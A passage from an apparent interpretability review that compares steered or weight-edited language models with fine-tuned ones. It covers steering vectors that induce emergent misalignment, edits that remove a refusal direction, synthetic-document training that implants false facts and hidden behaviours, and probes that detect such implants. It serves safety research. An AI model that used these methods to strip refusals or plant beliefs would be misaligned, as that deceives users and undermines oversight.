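All these models started from one checkpoint, so their agreement doesn't show whether networks trained from scratch would also agree. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads ranked highest for misalignment were in the same locations across three fine-tuned copies of a smaller model, though heads in the same location may not do the same job.

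Nadaf also tested an edit derived from the original model alone, before any fine-tuning. The model read identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace. Adding it to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% at the highest dose within the planned range, compared with 27.7% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

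Fine-tuning appears to rely on the same subspace. When Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 0%, compared with 27.5% for a random subspace of the same rank. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed the ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either fine-tuning had created other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, or removing the subspace is less effective at that stage.

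In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead built a vector from a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. They averaged δ(x) over 6,000 coding requests and added three times this average to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories, and in many of them it did so more often than the fine-tuned model. This fits the crosscoder finding that the original model's later layers can already respond to such directions.

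The fine-tuned model, however, inserted irrelevant code into its harmful answers more often than the steered model did, and it refused some requests that the steered model answered. The average shift omits effects of fine-tuning that vary between inputs, which may include the stray code. A vector computed from a retrained network also contains the average effect of retraining by construction. Its success is evidence that a constant shift can produce the behaviour, but not that someone working only with the original network would have found the same shift.

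### The direction training writes and the direction researchers read

Even if an edit matches retraining, the steering vector may not resemble the direction that training wrote into the weights. In the work by Soligo and colleagues, one adapter consisted of a single term vuᵀ, so it could write only along v. The cosine between v and the misalignment direction read from the activations was 0.04. Directly comparing a good steering vector with a weight update could therefore suggest that they have nothing in common.

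Nadaf warns against concluding that the activation direction and the adapter's direction are separate. In 5,120 dimensions, their cosine similarity of 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average for random directions. Removing the activation direction from the adapter's output also lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%. The activation shifts that the two directions caused became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers probably convert part of the adapter's output into the activation direction.

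Nadaf also found that acting on weights had a different effect from acting on activations. Blocking the persona subspace in the weight gradient, so that two sets of matrices could not learn to write along it, barely changed misalignment (26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block). Those runs trained fewer kinds of weights than the activation experiment, so the two interventions are not exact counterparts. The results still suggest comparing edited and retrained networks by their resulting activations at several layers, as well as by the changes made to each network.

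### An edit that changes a state

Steering can push a model towards an answer without changing its internal representation of the current state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that distinguishes steering that changes only the answer from steering that also changes this representation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle with eight states. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have been made, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The model writes down the state after every move.

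The researchers then edited the activations at the token for the current hidden bit, at layer 12, without changing the printed text. If s is the true state and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, the edited activation is

h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s)),

where μ is the average activation for a state and P keeps only a 16-dimensional subspace. The rules of the puzzle determine what should follow. If the next move flips the bit, a model that has had its bit changed from 0 to 1 should next write 0, while an unedited model should write 1.

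The model followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the puzzle with different rules for the hidden bit. Edits in random subspaces succeeded about 2% of the time. Two controls tested whether the edit had simply supplied an answer. In the first, the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move. The model's prediction changed to match, and the answer for the actual move beat the answer for the other move by 57 and 68 percentage points. In the second, they copied in an activation from a real run in which a different answer had followed. The model applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and gave the copied run's answer in the rest.

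A model fine-tuned only on the final answers stayed at chance under the same edit, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly from the edited token. The probe's accuracy is unsurprising, since the bit was printed there, but the result is a clear case of information that is present but unused. The main result also held in a Mistral model, at 93% and 94%. Shih and colleagues call the edited activations a register because later computation reads the value and updates it by the rules.

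The register worked through different circuits in different versions of the puzzle. In the first version, cutting one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second, cutting any single connection removed at most 24%, and cutting a set of four removed 69%. Two networks can therefore store a variable in a similar way and use it correctly while relying on different connections.

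A similar test could apply to a goal edit. If an edit sets the target to a particular square, the mouse should take whatever move leads there from its current position, and a different move when the walls change. A vector that only made "up" more likely would fail this test. The channel 55 edit partly passes, because the mouse often reached the chosen squares in different mazes.

### Vectors far larger than the natural change

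Shih and colleagues next examined function vectors, a standard kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first puzzle, function vectors produced the desired next state 64% of the time, not far below the register edit's 80%. The two edits had a cosine of only 0.25, and between 6% and 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the register subspace. The edits were clearly different at the layer where they were compared, though later layers might convert one into the other.

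The main comparison used two tasks, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten worked examples before the question. A shuffled version of the prompt paired the same answers with the wrong words. The researchers ran the shuffled prompt, intervened at the last token, and measured how much more probable the right answer became relative to an alternative. They scored no improvement as 0 and the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer as 1.

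| Change made to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, while the steering vectors had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2, which are 77 and 26 times as large. Copying the natural activation at that one layer gave less than 2% of the reference effect, as did scaling the steering vector down to the natural size. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked slightly better than the vector for the correct task. In Llama the effect was specific to the task, but the vector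 was still far too large to be recreating the natural activation.

The researchers ran two further tests for signs that the model had converted the vector into an internal state of its own. In the first, they added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the model had not quickly stored the vector in another form. In the second, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models mostly followed the swap, but the steering effect did not.

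The ratios of 77 and 26 support a narrower conclusion than they appear to. Shih and colleagues compared the steered model with the same model run on a correct prompt, not with a network retrained on the task. They tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They also added the vectors several layers before the attention heads that supplied them. At that earlier layer, the model may not yet have gathered the relevant information at the last token, in which case copying its activation could hardly have worked. The reference, by contrast, includes copies at the last layers, where activations almost determine the answer. The experiment does show that steering fails to recreate the natural activation at the layer where it is applied, but the model might form a similar state later or spread it over other tokens.

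Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the activations of a steered model. Exact reproduction is a demanding standard, since there are only countably many prompts and a small shift in nearly any direction would yield activations that none of them produce. The theorem also holds the weights fixed. A fine-tuned network has different weights and can reach activations that no prompt produces in the original, so the theorem does not rule out that steered activations match those of a retrained network.

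A direct version of the test would replace the correct prompt with a fine-tuned network. Researchers would copy the fine-tuned network's activations into the original network at one layer, then add the steering vector at the length of the average shift from fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' vector is already such a shift, and their main experiments used it at three times its natural size. That is much closer to natural size than 26 or 77 times, though the models, layers and behaviours all differ.

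### What later training does to a steering edit

Two networks that work alike inside should also respond alike to further training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested how edited networks respond. In five chat models, they weakened or removed a refusal direction d by subtracting a·ddᵀW from each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, where a is at most 1. In separate copies, they amplified a direction for short answers. They then trained all the weights, either on example answers to ordinary instructions, with refusals making up about 0.1% of the answers, or by reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

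| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 107.8 |
| Edited | 6% | 60.7 |
| Edited, then trained on worked answers | 61% | 68.6 |
| Edited, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |

Training on worked answers undid most of the refusal edit. The share of the edit's effect that remained ranged from 56% in one model to none in another. Two of the five models also lost most of their brevity. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table is not a fair comparison of them.

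Unlike the behaviour, the weights barely moved back towards their original values. Across all 20 runs, training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. The part of the update along d also had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the pattern that the edit had weakened or amplified. Because a cosine does not depend on the size of the update, this low value cannot be explained by fine-tuning moving weights very little compared with the edit. Training was evidently not restoring the old weights. Glass and colleagues infer that the models found another route to refusing, though they did not trace it or check whether d still controls refusal.

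If goals behave like refusals in this respect, an old goal could return after routine training even though the edit that suppressed it is still visible in the weights. Finding the edit there would therefore not show that the goal is still suppressed.

The study cannot show whether an edit is more fragile than retraining because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not compare their edited models with models trained into the same behaviour. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests might start refusing just as readily after the same 1,024 steps on the same data. Testing this would require several such models, matched to the edited one in their initial refusal rate.

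### What separates the matches from the mismatches

How a steering vector works may depend on how researchers obtain it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that vectors computed without optimisation, such as averages over prompts, often work less well than optimised ones. In the city task, the obvious way to compute a vector without optimisation is to subtract the activation for "City 12345" from the activation for "London". Wang and colleagues found that this kind of vector works in early layers, as the trained one does, but has a very low cosine similarity with it. However, vectors trained with different random seeds also had low cosine similarities with each other, so this result is only weak evidence that the computed vector works by a different mechanism.

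*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt and found the same pattern. Vectors from different methods had little in common, even at layers where they produced activations close to the prompted ones. Vectors trained together can divide the prompt's effect among layers in many ways.

The best evidence that averaging and optimisation can produce vectors that work through the same mechanism comes from research on refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared one averaged vector with two trained ones, all added at the same layer. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers found a circuit of about a tenth of the model's connections that was enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect. These circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a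 circuit found for one vector worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

All three steered models share the original's later weights, which makes common circuits more likely than in a fine-tuned network. The study also covers only one behaviour. Refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average when every attention score was frozen, whereas the backdoor vector depended on changing what the last token attended to. But the result is enough to reject a simple rule that trained vectors match retraining and averaged ones do not. Nadaf's subspace came from prompts alone, and it also produced the broad misalignment seen after fine-tuning.

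Two other differences explain the pattern better. One is whether the original network already had a usable direction for the behaviour, as it did in the closest matches. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and steering both find such a direction because circuits for many related tasks already respond to it. The original network plausibly had directions for recklessness and caution, but it may not have had one for pursuing a newly rewarded object. Retraining might then have to build something that no vector can switch on.

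The matches also come mostly from narrow LoRA fine-tuning, sometimes at a single layer, which favours changes along few directions. Earlier work on activation differences found that broad training on varied data leaves a much weaker constant shift, so after such training κ should be lower and a single vector should capture less of what changed.

An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning several copies of one network on the target objective, some on narrow data and some on varied data. Researchers would also build two steering vectors, one by averaging and one by optimisation. For each fine-tuned copy, they would report κ and test both vectors, scaled to the length of that copy's average shift. They would then repeat the register test, changing the surroundings while holding the edit fixed, to see whether later layers use the steered and retrained activations in the same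 way.

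## Implanted facts: edited, trained and genuine knowledge compared

Factual beliefs allow a cleaner comparison than refusals or harmful advice. Researchers can give a language model the same false fact by stating it in the prompt, by editing the weights directly, or by fine-tuning on documents that treat it as true. They can then compare the implanted fact with facts the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Factual statements are also easy to label as true or false, so researchers have plenty of examples for training a probe.

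Here, the edited network is a model whose weights were edited directly, and the retrained network is the original model fine-tuned on documents. A prompt changes only the input, but it is a useful third case because it can make a model repeat a claim it would otherwise reject.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods in *Believe It or Not*. They measured how much an implanted fact behaves like genuine knowledge, which they call belief depth, in three ways. Generality is whether the model applies the fact in tasks only loosely connected with it, and robustness is whether the model sticks to the fact under scrutiny and challenge. The third measure is whether probes give the same results for the fact as for genuine knowledge.

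Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B with one implanted fact at a time, from a set of 24:

| Type of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

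For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and kept the most effective one.

The direct edits used AlphaEdit, which treats a layer's weight matrix W as a store that returns a value for each key. The key k is the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and the value v is an output that leads to the new answer, 450°F. The edit adds a matrix Δ chosen so that (W + Δ)k is close to v, while Δx is close to zero for activations x from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which should leave other facts unchanged.

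For synthetic document fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. They then fine-tuned the target model on a mix of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They started each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which made the fine-tuned model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

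### How the implanted facts behaved

To test generality, the researchers asked a model implanted with the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models mostly gave answers consistent with the implanted facts, while directly edited models mostly did not. In the first two groups, egregious facts had less influence on practical tasks.

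Given how AlphaEdit works, a possible reason is that a question about maintenance budgets never produces an activation close to k, so the edit has no effect. The test was also difficult for AlphaEdit because the method replaces one association with another, so the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into short subject-object pairs. Adding more rewordings of each pair did not consistently help, but AlphaEdit might still do better on facts that fit in a single sentence.

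How widely a model applied an implanted fact also depended on the variety of its training documents. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, more variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. Two models can therefore give the same answer when asked directly about a fact but differ in how widely they apply it.

To test robustness, the researchers told models that they had been fine-tuned on something false, asked them to find the error in a text asserting the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Document-trained models defended most facts, but some egregiously false ones did not hold up. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

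Document-trained models abandoned the implanted falsehood much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But for most types of fact, a detailed account of the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily, so yielding to strong evidence doesn't show that a belief is shallow.

### Truth probes

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on each modified model, using 200 statements known to be true or false on unrelated subjects, such as whether a named entity is a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the implanted facts and counted a success only if it labelled the false version true and the real version false. A probe that guessed independently on the two statements would succeed 25% of the time. On this test, most facts implanted by prompting or document training looked like genuine knowledge, except the egregious ones.

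In a stricter test, the researchers used adversarial probes to look for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probes on 59 topics at a time and tested them on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts so that the probes could not succeed just by detecting recent training.

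The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts. The main exceptions were facts about recent events that had been implanted by training on documents. The probes missed all of those set after the model's training data ends and three of the five set before it.

A model may believe an implanted fact even if a probe can detect that it was implanted. Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe down into interpretable features and found that some concerned hypothetical scenarios and others concerned how normal or unsurprising something is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

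### Do internal similarity and robustness go together?

An internal comparison is most useful if it predicts behaviour that researchers have not tested. The results by method are mixed:

| Method | Applied to distant questions | Survives challenge | Standard probe reads as true | Adversarial probe reads as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly | Often not | Mostly | Rarely |
| Direct edit | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly not | Rarely |
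| Document training | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only recent events |

The standard probe tracks generality but not robustness, because prompted facts pass it but fail when challenged. However, when the prompt included an instruction to scrutinise beliefs, probe readings fell further for prompted facts than for document-trained ones. Probing both in neutral conditions and under challenge would therefore make the comparison more informative.

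The adversarial probe has the opposite problem, because it flagged the subtle facts, which generally held up well when document-trained models were challenged on them. But the two tests used different networks, one with a single implanted fact and the other with 40, so this mismatch is only suggestive.

The measures agree better across types of fact. Plausible facts tended to be robust and to resemble genuine knowledge internally, while egregious ones did worse on both measures. Plausibility alone could produce this pattern. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted the success of document training with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures. If plausibility correlated at √0.6, or about 0.77, with both robustness and the probe reading, those two would correlate at 0.6 even with no other connection between them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare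 facts that were equally plausible to the original model.

### Damage to other beliefs

Implanting a fact can also change how a model represents unrelated ones. The blog post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports probe results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In the original model, the probe gave plainly true statements an average probability of 0.90 of being true and plainly false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training on documents that implanted one of three egregious false facts reduced the gap to 0.78, 0.73 or 0.67, depending on the fact. The gap shrank even with a probe retrained on the modified model, so a rotated truth direction does not fully explain the change. Training on neutral dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause.

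The same post's results on generality are less favourable. Training on the false baking instructions raised the probability of the target statement from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probabilities of related statements barely changed. The post used a smaller model than Slocum and colleagues did in their main tests, and it measured probe readings, not behaviour.

### Grafting beliefs from another checkpoint

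Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, argue that much of this damage comes from applying document training too late. Developers usually pretrain a base model and then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Document training on the finished assistant can interfere with what post-training taught it. Grafting instead trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight change, Δ, to the assistant:

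θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

As the right-hand side shows, grafting aims to approximate document training followed by post-training, without repeating the post-training. It is a borderline edit because the assistant itself is not trained, but Δ comes from training on the documents.

The researchers implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B. They also stopped ordinary document training early, when belief in the facts roughly matched the grafted model's. The table shows scores out of 100. The third column measures how well the model separates real entities from invented ones, and the last measures how decisive its preferences are.

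| Model | Belief in implanted facts | Capability | Real versus invented | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Document-trained | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Document-trained, matched | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The last two models show about the same belief in the facts but differ greatly elsewhere, so implanting the belief doesn't require the damage. This qualifies the earlier result, since document-trained facts may look unusual inside a model partly because of the stage at which training introduced them. But the damage was probably milder in Slocum and colleagues' own models. When Nutter and colleagues added a similar document tag in another experiment, the document-trained models' average belief in invented entities fell from 59% to 28%.

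Nutter and colleagues also trained truth probes on the original assistant and applied them unchanged to models into which they had implanted hidden behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare. In Qwen3-14B, the AUC for telling real entities from fictional ones was 0.84 in the original, 0.75 in the grafted models and 0.65 in the document-trained ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82. These probes tested knowledge unrelated to the implanted beliefs. As with any transferred probe, a lower AUC could also mean that the truth direction had rotated.

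### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

Slocum and colleagues found that prompting did not produce deep beliefs, but this result depends partly on the model. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag before its document. They then put new false facts in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it agreed with the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

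As an internal measure, they counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the readout of a Jacobian lens, a linear map that estimates which words a middle layer's activations are pushing the output towards. They fitted the lens on the original model. The count was high when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. It was much lower in the fine-tuned model, about the same as in a model document-trained on that fact.

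Yet the fine-tuned model was more likely than the document-trained ones to give up the fact when a user pushed back. Two kinds of implanted belief can look alike on an internal measure but differ in robustness. The lens and the standard truth probe also gave conflicting results for ordinary prompting. The probe classified most prompted facts as true, while the lens showed signs of rejection. These results came from different models and facts, but the conflict is still a reason to use more than one internal measure. A low count of falsity words may also mean only that the model has stopped flagging the fact as false, not that it represents the fact as true.

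### From facts to goals

These methods depend on labels that are not available for goals. A goal such as "go to the corner" is neither true nor false, and researchers have no ready list of objectives that a network is known to hold. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that, even for facts, language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and left normative beliefs to future work.

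Models that match on facts can also differ in their values. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on documents about an AI that promotes animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They compared it with a grafted model and one that had the document training last. All three gave the invented entities in the documents a 94% to 95% chance of being real. But on a 100-point scale for how strongly they expressed the animal welfare value, the model trained on the documents first scored 46, the grafted model 72 and the model trained on them last 66, compared with 29 for a control. Similarly, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming and other issues changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in later tasks, while training on politically slanted conversations did affect that behaviour.

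A retrained network may also be a poor reference if it pursues the target objective only in situations that resemble its training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that asserted false facts, with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted them. A network fine-tuned on a target objective might be similarly limited, so researchers should test how general and robust its goal is before using its internals as a standard.

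A similar adversarial probe could test for implanted goals. Researchers could take many maze networks that seek objects of different colours and shapes, edit some towards a new object, and give others a sham edit towards the object they already seek. The second group would correspond to the implanted true facts. Researchers could then train a probe to tell the two groups apart and test it on objects left out of its training. This would show whether edited-in goals share a trace that the editing procedure alone does not leave.

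## What a match or mismatch shows about the goal

A probe might distinguish edited-in goals from trained ones by detecting a difference unrelated to the goal. Whether the difference is related depends on what people mean when they say an edit changed a network's goal, and they could mean at least three things.

### Three claims about an edit

The behavioural claim is that the edited network acts as if it had the new goal. The mechanistic claim is that it contains a variable for the new goal, such as the position of its current target, and that later layers use this variable to choose actions. The equivalence claim is that training on the target objective could have produced the edited network.

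Evidence for the behavioural claim has to come from situations where the old and new goals require different actions, and it is stronger if the network's choices form a stable pattern. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to measure that stability. The researchers put their agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Similar accuracy for an edited network would indicate consistent preferences, while much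 lower accuracy might mean that its choices were inconsistent.

The mechanistic claim requires interventions, such as the register test or swapping activations, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. To support the equivalence claim, we need a population of retrained networks for comparison.

The equivalence claim is the most demanding of the three, but it doesn't guarantee the other two. Training on the target objective might produce a network that has no separate variable for its goal, or one that pursues something else. An edited network could then match the retrained ones perfectly and still have the wrong goal.

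### What it takes to have a goal

Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents. Philosophers have worked on the similar problem of attributing beliefs and desires, and desires are the closest equivalent in their theories to a network's goals.

Interpretationists hold that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for a system to have beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Daniel Dennett's version, on which a system has a belief if attributing that belief helps capture a pattern in its behaviour that would be hard to see by treating it as a physical object or a designed device. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains the corresponding view of desires, on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote. If this is right, showing that the edited and retrained networks behave alike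 nearly settles whether they have the same goal, provided the pattern also holds in situations nobody has tested. An internal mismatch matters only as a clue that the two networks will behave differently in some situation.

Interpretationists differ over what evidence to use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Donald Davidson, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts. On Lewis's approach, an interpreter could also use a network's activations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism from a supplemented kind, on which behaviour is sufficient only if certain background conditions hold. One reason to add such conditions is that some pure versions might imply that a thermometer has desires. If one condition were that the system has an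 internal goal variable, the mechanistic claim would matter too.

Representationalists, who are probably the majority, hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents what the system believes and plays the right role in its thinking. Applied to goals, this view makes the mechanistic claim central. A mismatch counts against the edit if the edited network has no state that represents the new target and drives its actions, but not if both networks have such a state and encode it differently.

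Some representationalists, such as Ruth Millikan, also think that what a state represents depends partly on its history. Two states with the same causes and effects can then represent different things because they acquired their functions differently. On this view, an edited network could have exactly the same weights as a retrained one and still not represent the same goal. This seems too strict here, because two identical networks would behave the same way in every situation.

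Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that behavioural tests depend on how researchers formalise goals and agents, and that internal tests depend on what researchers take the internal states to mean. This is a serious problem for deciding whether a single network has a goal, but less so for comparing two networks, because researchers can apply the same definition to both. A different definition might still change the verdict.

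### One goal, many mechanisms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be a single kind of brain state, since animals as different as humans and octopuses seem to feel it. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor made a similar point with mousetraps, which can work in many ways. Different mechanisms may also implement the same goal, as Rajcic and Søgaard argued with their two cheese-seeking systems.

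Ken Aizawa describes "compensatory differences", in which a change to one part of a system offsets a change to another, so the whole system still does the same thing. The two copying networks from earlier differ in this way, because one triples a hidden coordinate and then divides it by three.

But some internal differences make the function different. For two systems to have the same function through different mechanisms, Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger require them to be "differently the same", meaning that they must differ in the features that lead us to classify them together. For example, suppose one mouse finds the corner by following walls and another by using coordinates. Both count as corner-seekers because of how they get to the corner, and they differ in how they get there, so they plausibly have one goal with two mechanisms. But suppose the mice find the corner in the same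 way, and one also has a cheese detector that pulls it off course in one maze out of fifty. The detector explains why that mouse sometimes does something else, rather than giving it a second way of seeking the corner.

In reply to Putnam, Lewis argued that identities between mental and physical states can hold within a particular domain, so pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Similarly, a goal might take many forms across all possible networks but only one among networks with the same architecture and training recipe. A reference population of retrained networks can test this. If they all encode the goal in the same way and the edited network does not, the mismatch needs an explanation. It still wouldn't prove that the goals differ, because editing is not part of the recipe and may have produced the same goal in a different form.

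### A false belief in place of a new goal

Chalmers points out that finding an active concept inside a network does not show what attitude the network takes toward it. A network might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it aims to cause one. An edit can likewise change what a network believes without changing its goal.

One of Chalmers's examples is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Suppose someone wants it to heat the room to 80. They could turn the dial to 80, or leave it at 70 and make the sensor read 10 degrees too low. Either way, the heater would come on at the same room temperatures, because it responds only to the difference between the dial and the reading. Telling the two changes apart requires something besides the heater that depends on the sensor. If the sensor also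 triggers a frost alarm when it reads 40, the altered sensor will trigger it when the room is at 50.

The channel 55 edit resembles altering a sensor. It makes the network represent cheese at a chosen square where there is none, but doesn't change the later layers that turn the cheese's location into moves. The mouse is therefore still drawn to cheese but acts on false information about where the cheese is, even if it follows the same path as an agent trained to reach that square.

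Mini and colleagues describe their edits as steering which goals the network pursued, but some of their observations fit better with the edits giving it a false belief about where the cheese was. The unedited network sometimes ignores real cheese, and the edited network sometimes ignores the false location. When the researchers copied in cheese channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. An agent that had learned to seek the chosen square should not ignore it selectively.

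These observations are not conclusive, because squares far from the route to the corner are hard to reach under any of the edits. A better test would use the rule that Mini and colleagues fitted to the unedited network, in which each of three distances made the network less likely to go for the cheese. If the edit creates a false belief about cheese, that rule should also predict when the mouse goes to the false location. Researchers could also put real cheese elsewhere in the maze. A mouse with a false belief should choose between the two locations much as the original network chooses between two real pieces of cheese, whereas an agent trained only to reach the chosen square should ignore the real cheese.

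The cheese vector is A₁ − A₀, where A₁ is the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square and cheese in the maze, and A₀ is the activations with the cheese removed. Subtracting the vector from A₁ gives exactly A₀, so every later layer receives what it would have received from a maze without cheese. At the starting square, the edited network therefore chooses each action with the same probability as the original network would in the same maze without cheese.

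This is only approximate once the mouse leaves the starting square, because the vector stays the same while the mouse moves. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that removed the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is, so this one seems to hide cheese at a particular place.

The top-right vector looks more like a change of goal. It often works in other mazes, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But they computed it from two versions of a maze, only one of which had a path to the extreme corner, so the vector might instead signal to later layers that such a path exists.

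Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. Editing activations could still change a standing goal. A fixed vector added on every input works like a bias, one of the constants a network stores alongside its weights, so leaving it on permanently makes the change as lasting as a weight edit. The cheese vector doesn't work this way because it has to change with the position of the cheese.

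### Which mismatches matter

An internal mismatch between an edited network and a retrained one could have several causes, each of which predicts something about behaviour. Suppose the target objective is to go to the corner and ignore the cheese:

| Cause of the mismatch | Example | Behavioural prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seed variation | The networks order their units differently | In new mazes, the edited network disagrees with retrained ones about as often as they disagree with one another |
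| A feature irrelevant to the goal | The edited network still records where the cheese is but never uses it | Moving the cheese does not change where either network goes |
| A surviving old goal | A weakened cheese-seeking circuit still affects the choice of action | Some arrangements of cheese draw the edited network off its route but not the retrained ones |

Tests can easily miss the surviving goal. Suppose the log-odds that the mouse turns towards the cheese are c − 5, where c is the strength of the cheese signal. If c never exceeds 2 in the test mazes, the mouse turns towards the cheese at most 5% of the time. With cheese right next to the mouse, c might be 6, and it would turn towards the cheese 73% of the time. The tests should therefore include very strong signals, such as cheese beside the route or several pieces at once. Relearning tests can help find a circuit that no arrangement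 of cheese activates.

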